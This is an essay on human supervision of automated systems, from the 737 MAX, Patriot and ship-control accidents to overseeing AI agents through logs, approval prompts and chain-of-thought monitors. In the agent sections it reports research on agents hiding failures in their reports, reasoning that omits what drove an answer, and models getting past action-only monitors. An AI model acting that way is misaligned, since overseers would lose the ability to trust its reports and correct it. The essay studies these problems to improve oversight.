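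The Ethiopian crew had a different problem. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots about the repeated nose-down movements and instructed them to cut power to the motor and leave it off. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But these switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew could not stop the automatic movements and still use the motor themselves. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches had stopped only the automatic trim. The new design removed that option, although Boeing had otherwise tried to keep the cockpit familiar.

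With the power off, the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew may have restored the power so they could use electric trim, but the recorded data cannot confirm this.

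The main cause was the software and the process that approved it. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, or acted only once, the old cockpit would probably have been good enough for these flights. The interface affected the crews' chances of recovering. The NTSB noted when it published its recommendations that its report examined the assumptions behind the design and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

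### What regulators and Congress required

The NTSB made seven nonbinding recommendations to the FAA. One was that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond correctly to a fault should account for every alert the fault can set off. Another was that aircraft should have diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

The FAA's November 2020 conditions for returning the MAX to service focused on the software. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for when the sensors disagree.

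Congress went further with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after late December 2022 unless the plane's alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to do first. The 737 had no such system, and two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions are safer with the same cockpit in each.

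Congress exempted the two versions in December 2022, but attached conditions that apply to the whole MAX family. Boeing must add another, calculated measure of the wing's angle and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must retrofit existing aircraft within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the MAX 10. The shut-off gives pilots a control they lacked on the accident flights, when the columns shook throughout and the pilots could not easily stop them. But pilots must still work out for themselves which alert matters most.

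A modern alerting system would not necessarily have solved this problem. The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. The A330 had a centralised electronic system for displaying failures, but French investigators concluded that its successive messages did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly or match the messages to the right procedure. Sorting alerts by severity helps less when one fault triggers several alerts and none of them identifies the fault.

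### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system also changed a great deal behind its console. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on how the Army fits weapons to their operators, describes how Patriot gradually shifted from manual to supervisory control over about 25 years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

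According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The Tornado's icon indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer had compared the aircraft's flight profile with criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait. It also failed to answer an automatic signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

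An icon of this kind shows the crew which category the computer chose, but not how closely the target fits it or how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advised the Pentagon on Patriot's performance, counted about 41,000 friendly flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only one in 20,500, but real missiles were so rare that those two mistakes made up 18% of the US units' engagements. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, there would have been about eight false missile icons and nine real ones.

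Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide before they mistakenly shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. At about 10 bits per second, the Patriot crew could have taken in some 600 bits in a minute or 100 in ten seconds. Either would be enough to absorb a clear warning that the identification was doubtful, but only the longer time would leave much opportunity to check it with someone else. Waiting would probably have helped, since the British inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

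The battery also lacked a view of the wider airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Every coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted method to identify itself as friendly, but the crew had not loaded the codes for it.

The Tornado's cockpit also lacked an indication. The aircraft sent no identification, most likely because the equipment had lost power, and investigators found that the cockpit might not show certain failures of this kind. The crew could follow the procedures for returning without working identification only if they knew about the fault. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure, which a single light could provide.

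The Patriot crew could have prevented the shootdown by holding their fire. The British inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement, and according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found no negligence. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

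The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls: unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a way of operating that did not suit the war. The board included the displays, the software and the largely automatic procedures in the third shortfall. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The evidence against the display itself is limited. The British inquiry's list of contributory factors includes the classification criteria, training, rules and missing communications, but not the display. A working reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement without any change to the console. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that investigators of the F/A-18 incident pointed to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much,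 because earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, and the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor trained crews to expect it.

The Army's methods of assessing Patriot had also failed to keep up with its automation. Hawley found that Army specialists still examined controls, displays and symbols and collected users' opinions, much as they had when people operated the system manually. They paid too little attention to whether operators could still supervise it. A clearer icon could have passed these assessments without giving the crew any better reason to doubt what it showed.

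In December 2004, the Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics (U.S. Army, 2004). In a later test of revised software, Hawley and colleagues still saw friendly-fire incidents, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. The Army was also testing a larger coordination centre to take over firing decisions from two people in a van. More people and more information might improve a decision, but they could also use up the few seconds available to make it.

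### Interface rules for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012, sets explicit interface requirements for weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status, which should prevent missing indications. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take. It must also provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

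These requirements match the three failures well, but they contain no numbers, such as a limit on how out of date a status display may be or a minimum time for an operator to understand a warning and stop an engagement. The Patriot console of 2003 could arguably have met them, since its icon was easy to read and its crew could hold fire. Other parts of the directive address the causes of the Tornado incident more directly, by requiring realistic tests and operator training on the system's limitations.

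Senior officials must normally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, though their interfaces must still meet the requirements. Operators of these systems are likely to have the least time to respond, so the exemption removes a layer of review where supervision is hardest.

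The Pentagon last updated its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The new version was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 requirements seem to remain in force.

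The scope of the rules may matter as much as their wording. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when a separate weapon fires. Much like the Patriot crew, an officer who approves a target on such software's advice sees a conclusion on a screen and has to decide how far to trust it.

Military planners expect supervision to become more common. Revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes a possible future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. The reply describes current practice, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the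 doctrine. But if AI starts the actions, the person monitoring it has to notice a problem in time to intervene and can no longer prevent an action just by not starting it.

The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI encourage real-time monitoring, but compliance is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may change, but engineers can hardly design a good monitoring display before someone decides who will use it.

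### Air traffic control and the Newark outages

Air traffic control is weak in a different way, because its displays depend on old communication links. In a 2024 assessment by the Government Accountability Office, the FAA rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable, for reasons such as outdated functions and scarce spare parts.

On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft into and out of Newark lost both radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds. Their radar screens failed again for about as long on 9 May. In 90 seconds, an airliner at 250 knots, the usual US speed limit below 10,000 feet, travels about 11.6 kilometres. The radar failure was an extreme case of late information, and the radio failure left controllers unable to give instructions. Pilots could still fly their aircraft and use their onboard collision warnings, so the aircraft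 were not immediately out of control when they lost supervision.

A modern screen would also have gone blank, because the fault was in the telecommunications that supplied it. The FAA's management decisions contributed too. In July 2024, it had moved responsibility for Newark's airspace from Long Island to Philadelphia to ease a staff shortage, but the radar data still passed through equipment in New York, so controllers depended more on the old links than before. The FAA responded by adding data lines, replacing copper with optical fibre and installing a backup.

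Congress provided $12.5 billion in July 2025 for a national programme to replace air traffic control equipment, and the FAA hired the contractor Peraton that December to manage the work. In January 2026, the FAA chose RTX and Indra to replace up to 612 radars by June 2028. These contracts address failing equipment, but new radars and cables won't by themselves make a controller's display easier to understand.

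The FAA has reason to be cautious about replacing everything at once. In the 1990s, it spent more than $3.5 billion on the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to modernise air traffic control. Hawley attributes the system's failure to controllers' reluctance to accept it and to tests that suggested it might not be reliable enough. The overambitious replacement prolonged the problem it was meant to solve, because the old equipment then had to stay in use longer.

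### A new touchscreen on an old kind of ship

Newer controls can also introduce failures that older ones did not have. The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain controlled its steering and engines through touchscreens. On 21 August 2017, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console. The crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering was working at the other console. The two throttles were not linked, so when the crew tried to slow down, only the left propeller slowed at first, which helped turn the ship towards the tanker's path. The crew regained control too late, about three minutes after the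 mistaken transfer.

The controls let the crew enter the commands they wanted, but the sailors did not notice which console had the steering or that the throttles were moving separately. With physical levers, a sailor can feel the difference between moving one throttle and moving two, even while looking out of the window.

NTSB investigators concluded that the touchscreen's design had made these errors more likely. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on temporary assignment from a ship with different controls. In 2019, after complaints from crews, the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with this system. Better throttles could have prevented one of the errors, but the crew would still have needed to know how to transfer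 the steering.

### The case for keeping familiar equipment

Familiar equipment has advantages that feature comparisons tend to leave out. Operators can use it under stress without searching for a control, maintenance staff know how it fails, and people can move between machines without confusing their layouts. A replacement has to be enough of an improvement to outweigh the mistakes people will make while learning it.

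Keeping a familiar cockpit saves money on retraining and certification, but it helps pilots only if the aircraft also behaves in a familiar way. The prospect of those savings can distort a design. A congressional investigation of the 737 MAX found that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the new model. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to keep the cockpit familiar and to present MCAS as a minor addition that pilots did not need to learn about.

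New interfaces can also require more training. An Army evaluation that Hawley cites found that the revised Patriot software required more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley criticises testers for concentrating on hardware and software and treating the operators as secondary. When test participants are poorly trained, it is difficult to tell whether a bad result comes from the interface or from the training.

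When a familiar system lacks one indication or control, such as a warning light in the Tornado or physical throttles on the destroyer, adding it is usually cheaper and less risky than replacing the whole interface. But each new alert competes with the existing ones for the operator's attention. An addition is also unlikely to be enough when automation has changed the operator's job from doing the work to supervising it, as happened with Patriot.

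Designers can learn which kind of change they need by testing the old and new interfaces on ordinary crews with the same training they will have in service. The test should reproduce the underlying fault and every alert it sets off, and measure how long people take to find the cause and stop the machine. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts, so they could not show whether pilots would pick out the stabilizer problem from everything else happening in the cockpit.

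## Supervising software agents through text, logs and approval prompts

Most people supervise software agents with tools made for other purposes: chat windows for messaging, logs for tracing faults, and displays of code changes for programmers to check each other's work. These tools were adequate when a person did most of the work. A software agent can now work for hours between messages, so its supervisor has to find a few important mistakes in a large amount of text.

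### What a supervisor sees

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The programmer can follow the work through five views.

| View | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The agent's account of its progress | Steps the agent did not mention or described wrongly |
| Tool log | Commands, file changes and web requests, with their results | Why the agent took each step |
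| Code changes | Lines added and removed in each file | Effects on parts of the program that stayed the same |
| Permission request | One action, before the agent takes it | How the action fits into the rest of the plan |
| Visible reasoning | The steps the model wrote out before acting | Influences on the model that never appeared in the text |

The log is usually the most reliable view because ordinary software records it as the agent acts, while the model itself writes the chat messages and the reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures in their reports. A message that all tests passed can therefore mislead a supervisor much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. The log contains the actual test results, but they may be among thousands of other lines.

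Customers often cannot see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared what AI companies disclosed in May 2026, found that OpenAI provided only summaries and a count of the tokens used. Anthropic offered full text, a summary or nothing, and several of its strongest models showed nothing by default. One reason for withholding the full reasoning is that outsiders could use it to train a copy of the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

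### More text than anyone can read

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks, the agents produced about 140 million tokens of output, including a compiler of 100,000 lines. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb, the output is equivalent to 105 million words. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed for non-fiction that Xie and Alanwar cite, reading it would take

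105,000,000 / 238 ≈ 441,000 minutes, or 7,350 hours

One person reading the agents' output for eight hours a day would need 919 working days, or more than three and a half years. Keeping up with the agents over ten working days would have taken 92 readers. The true number is probably higher, since much of the output was code, which takes longer to read than prose.

At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, one person could check the finished compiler in 250 hours, or about six weeks. Carlini relied mainly on automated tests instead, which suited a compiler because programmers already have large collections of test programs with known correct results. No such collection exists for checking an agent that reorganises a company's customer records.

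The amount of work per supervisor is also growing. According to a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent to the prime minister in November 2026, as reported by Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher directs agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, down from about two hours at the start of the year.

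### Approving without reading

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. By Shannon's formula, a reply that is "yes" 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits on average. If the user approves a request without reading it, the reply carries no information about whether the action is safe.

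The approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. If 93% of the requests are reasonable, an attentive user will approve about that many. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also looking at review times. Reviewers have probably stopped checking if they spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or if they spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.

Anthropic's data also suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped routinely approving actions and watched for problems instead, which is sensible if they notice the problems in time. They may also have given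 the agent harder tasks.

Some researchers would not count routine approval as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a distinction between a person whose approval a process needs to continue and a person outside the process who can correct it. In their view, a person who routinely approves every output is only a step in the process.

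Approval prompts can stop an agent before it does something irreversible, but they work better when they are rare. A programmer who has ten minutes a day for permission requests can spend three seconds on each of 200 requests, enough to read about 12 words. With only ten requests, the programmer could spend a minute on each and find out which database a command will delete.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

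Approving code takes more work than clicking to approve an action, because the reviewer has to decide whether the code will work. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need a full working day to review eight times as much with the same care.

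A 2025 analysis by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more sets of code changes, and review time rose by 91%. The comparison cannot prove that AI caused either increase. The review time may include time that changes spent waiting for a reviewer, and queues lengthen sharply as reviewers approach full workload.

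People can be demanding reviewers when they know the work well enough to recognise a bad suggestion and are responsible for the result. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers used AI tools on projects they knew well and were responsible for. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The tools were much weaker than today's, so this rate is out of date.

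This knowledge fades when an agent writes most of the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers who supervised coding agents and had become mentally distant from the code they had to review. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work. They fail when the agent has misunderstood the task, especially if it also wrote the tests, which will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

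### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs weaken the abilities people need to supervise agents. They say people must supervise an agent while it works, because developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, and someone who checks the final result may miss mistakes or find them too late to reverse them. The supervisor therefore has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step and anticipate its consequences, while also trying to do their own work.

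Supervising software agents takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, which people maintain through practice. Supervisors get less practice as agents do more of the work, a problem Bainbridge warned about in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing AI erodes people's ability to oversee it, citing studies that link extended AI use with weaker critical thinking, lost skills and reduced vigilance.

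Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, so training on these approvals could reward how smoothly a plan reads over whether it is sound. The next model would then be harder to supervise. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

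They answer three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.
- *Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.* They partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not use an explanation well, and that a better screen cannot fix an exhausting work schedule.
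- *Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences cannot provide it if people prefer answers that discourage checking.

The evidence for lasting harm is the weakest part of the case. Much of it comes from self-reports or from AI use in general rather than from supervising agents. For example, lower brain connectivity while someone writes an essay with AI does not show that the person has permanently lost a skill. The decline may also be avoidable, since airline pilots keep up rarely used skills by practising in simulators. This supports the main recommendation to plan for the supervisor's needs from the start.

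Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six types:

- *Strategic friction* makes people think before they approve. They might record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer what evidence would change their mind.
- *Decision design* saves attention for important choices. The agent works within set limits, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the supervisor reviews related changes together.
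- *Behavioural monitoring* measures how well people supervise, for example by planting known errors in the agent's output.
- *Training and exercises* include regular work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* measures include breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- *Role design* gives the job to someone who has the right expertise, does not benefit from approving the work and has no output target that discourages careful checking.

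Planted errors are especially useful because they directly measure whether a supervisor catches mistakes, but small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 86%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring for surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

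Some of the remedies conflict with each other. Reviewing related changes together is less tiring than approving each one, but the supervisor sees them only after the agent has made them. This works for unreleased code, but not for a payment or a deleted database. Nearly all the remedies also take up working time, which most companies use agents to save.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

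Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for three months as part of their regular work. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and give feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If eight tutors each reviewed five conversations a week for twelve weeks, their reviews would come to 480, or about 19% of the interactions if each was a separate conversation. The tutors found this manageable but tedious. They did not know whether their feedback had any effect, and they disagreed about what the assistant should do. Some felt the task took them away from helping students, which was why they had become tutors.

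In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What tutors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by length and other features | Made the work more varied and gave tutors more control |
| Peer sharing | Discuss conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted comments more often |
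| Revised assistant | See the assistant follow instructions based on their earlier feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Mark conversations to return to | Little needed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messages | Write to a student directly | Allowed targeted help, but students could not reply |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher, and the eighth gave the same rating. Although the tutors liked sharing cases, all but one rated the task the same or worse for feeling connected to other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked.

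Two problems remained that no screen could solve. The first was that the tutors' feedback rarely reached the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it affected students. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system over time. People doing systemic oversight usually have to wait to see results, but these tutors saw a result only once.

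The other problem was that nobody had decided what good behaviour was. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can help people find and discuss such disagreements, but someone responsible for the course has to set the standard. The same applies when reviewers of a company's coding agent disagree about whether speed or simplicity matters more.

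The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for about three weeks. It examined how the work felt, so it cannot show whether the changes helped tutors catch more mistakes. Faas and colleagues see a possible conflict between the two aims. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's explanations, but people who learn a subject from an AI may become less able to judge it independently.

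### Visible reasoning may become less informative

By reading an agent's reasoning, a supervisor can spot a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. It also warned that changes in training could weaken this advantage.

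A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them, so these figures may overstate how much the reasoning leaves out.

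Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI, the UK institute that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

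AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated security tests, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the tests do not show how often it happens in normal use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on this work, reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected. The decline affects the safeguard of having one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical.

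OpenAI researchers found likely causes in how companies build models. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. The first ability improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

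perplexity = 2^H

where H is the average uncertainty in bits per token. At three bits, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so the ability to work without written reasoning tends to come with general progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports the same relationship in evidence gathered from several sources.

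Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning and that further training seemed to reduce it. Both abilities are indirect measures. For example, a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out.

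Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, measured in Shannon's way by how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. However, reasoning that helps predict the output may still omit important influences on it, and it is not yet known whether the training works as well on the largest models.

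Supervisors could use regular measurements to judge how far to rely on visible reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring this reasoning to work, and proposes an indicator for each. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 59%. If models exchanged activations instead of text, supervisors would have no written reasoning to read.

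### Summaries, escalation and visual displays

People can't read everything an agent writes, so another system has to choose what they see. The three main approaches are to summarise the work, pass on only suspicious cases, or visualise the agent's behaviour, each of which saves time by leaving out some of the information.

*Summaries* leave out details, and the summarising model determines which ones. A supervisor who reads only that an agent "updated the payment settings" can't tell that it also switched off a fraud check. The summary is more trustworthy if a separate program compares it with the log, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Linking each statement to the relevant log entries would also let people check details without reading the whole log.

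An agent's reasoning can mislead a model that reads it, much as it can mislead a person. Exame reports a simulation in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitoring model missed about a fifth of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, but about half when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many cases it covered. In other experiments, seeing the reasoning helped monitors find problems, so the extra text can help or hinder depending on the task and the monitor.

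*Escalation* hides from people the cases that automated checks classify as harmless. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal agents in four automated stages before people respond: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI says elsewhere that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. This is a better default than an approval prompt that people accept out of habit, because running out of time leads to a pause. The monitoring needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers.

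An invented example shows why a company would want several layers of checks. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, and ten are harmful. A first check catches eight of the ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000. At half an hour per flag, people would need about 504 hours a day to review them all. A second check that keeps 90% of the real problems and 2% of the false alarms would leave about 27 flags, or 14 hours of work.

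Two people could handle that, but an average of 2.8 of the ten harmful actions would never reach them. The number would be higher if both checks tended to miss the same actions, which is more likely when they use models from the same family. To find out what the checks miss, people also need to review a random sample of unflagged actions. A sample of 200 would almost never include one of the missed harmful actions, so random review works best when combined with planted errors.

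*Visual displays* leave out the content of the work. A designer could colour each step by its type, or draw a hundred agents as dots that turn red when a detector flags a possible problem. People can notice one red dot among many green ones far faster than they can read a hundred logs. But a dot with four possible colours carries at most two bits and, like the Patriot icon, shows only a program's conclusion, so it stays green if the detector misses a problem.

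Pictures are more useful when they show facts that software can check exactly. A supervisor can set limits on an agent's task, even though no physical law describes good code the way conservation of mass describes a tank of water. In the online shop example, a display could outline the files that belong to the payment page and mark every change to other files. It could do the same for the websites the agent contacts and the money it spends. This would reveal an agent that had strayed from its task, even if nobody had anticipated how, but not a mistake inside the permitted files.

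### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these design questions a legal matter. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to count as high-risk, though an ordinary coding agent usually does not. Faas and colleagues note that the article may also apply to educational AI that helps grade or assess students.

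Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the article explicitly includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
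- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A chat window with a stop button could satisfy the last of these duties, but probably not the first if the important events are hard to find in a log of several thousand lines. The article does not limit how much material a person may have to review or set a minimum time for a decision. The only number it specifies is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

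Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without considering whether people can realistically do it. A provider subject to Article 14 could answer this criticism by testing the interface on ordinary staff at a normal workload, with known faults in the system's output, and publishing how many of the faults the staff catch.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

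## When a narrower channel is safer

An interface that lets a supervisor override a machine, as Article 14 requires, gives the same power to anyone who breaks into it. A display channel that lets a machine show its supervisor anything also lets it show something misleading. Designers therefore sometimes have good reason to keep a channel narrow, so that it can carry only a few different messages, even when a wider one would make ordinary work easier.

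### Trucks that nobody can steer from a distance

Aurora's trucks have no remote steering, braking or acceleration, which Interiano presents partly as a security measure because neither the company's staff nor "external actors" can remotely control a truck on the road. An attacker who took over an assistant's account could send false advice, but the truck would still check it against its own sensors. A vehicle built for direct teleoperation has to follow remote commands, so an attacker who controlled the link could drive it.

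Leaving out remote driving blocks only one route of attack. An attacker who could alter the truck's software might still control the steering. False advice can also do harm when the vehicle cannot check it, as when a wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. An attacker with a stolen account could give the same answer on purpose.

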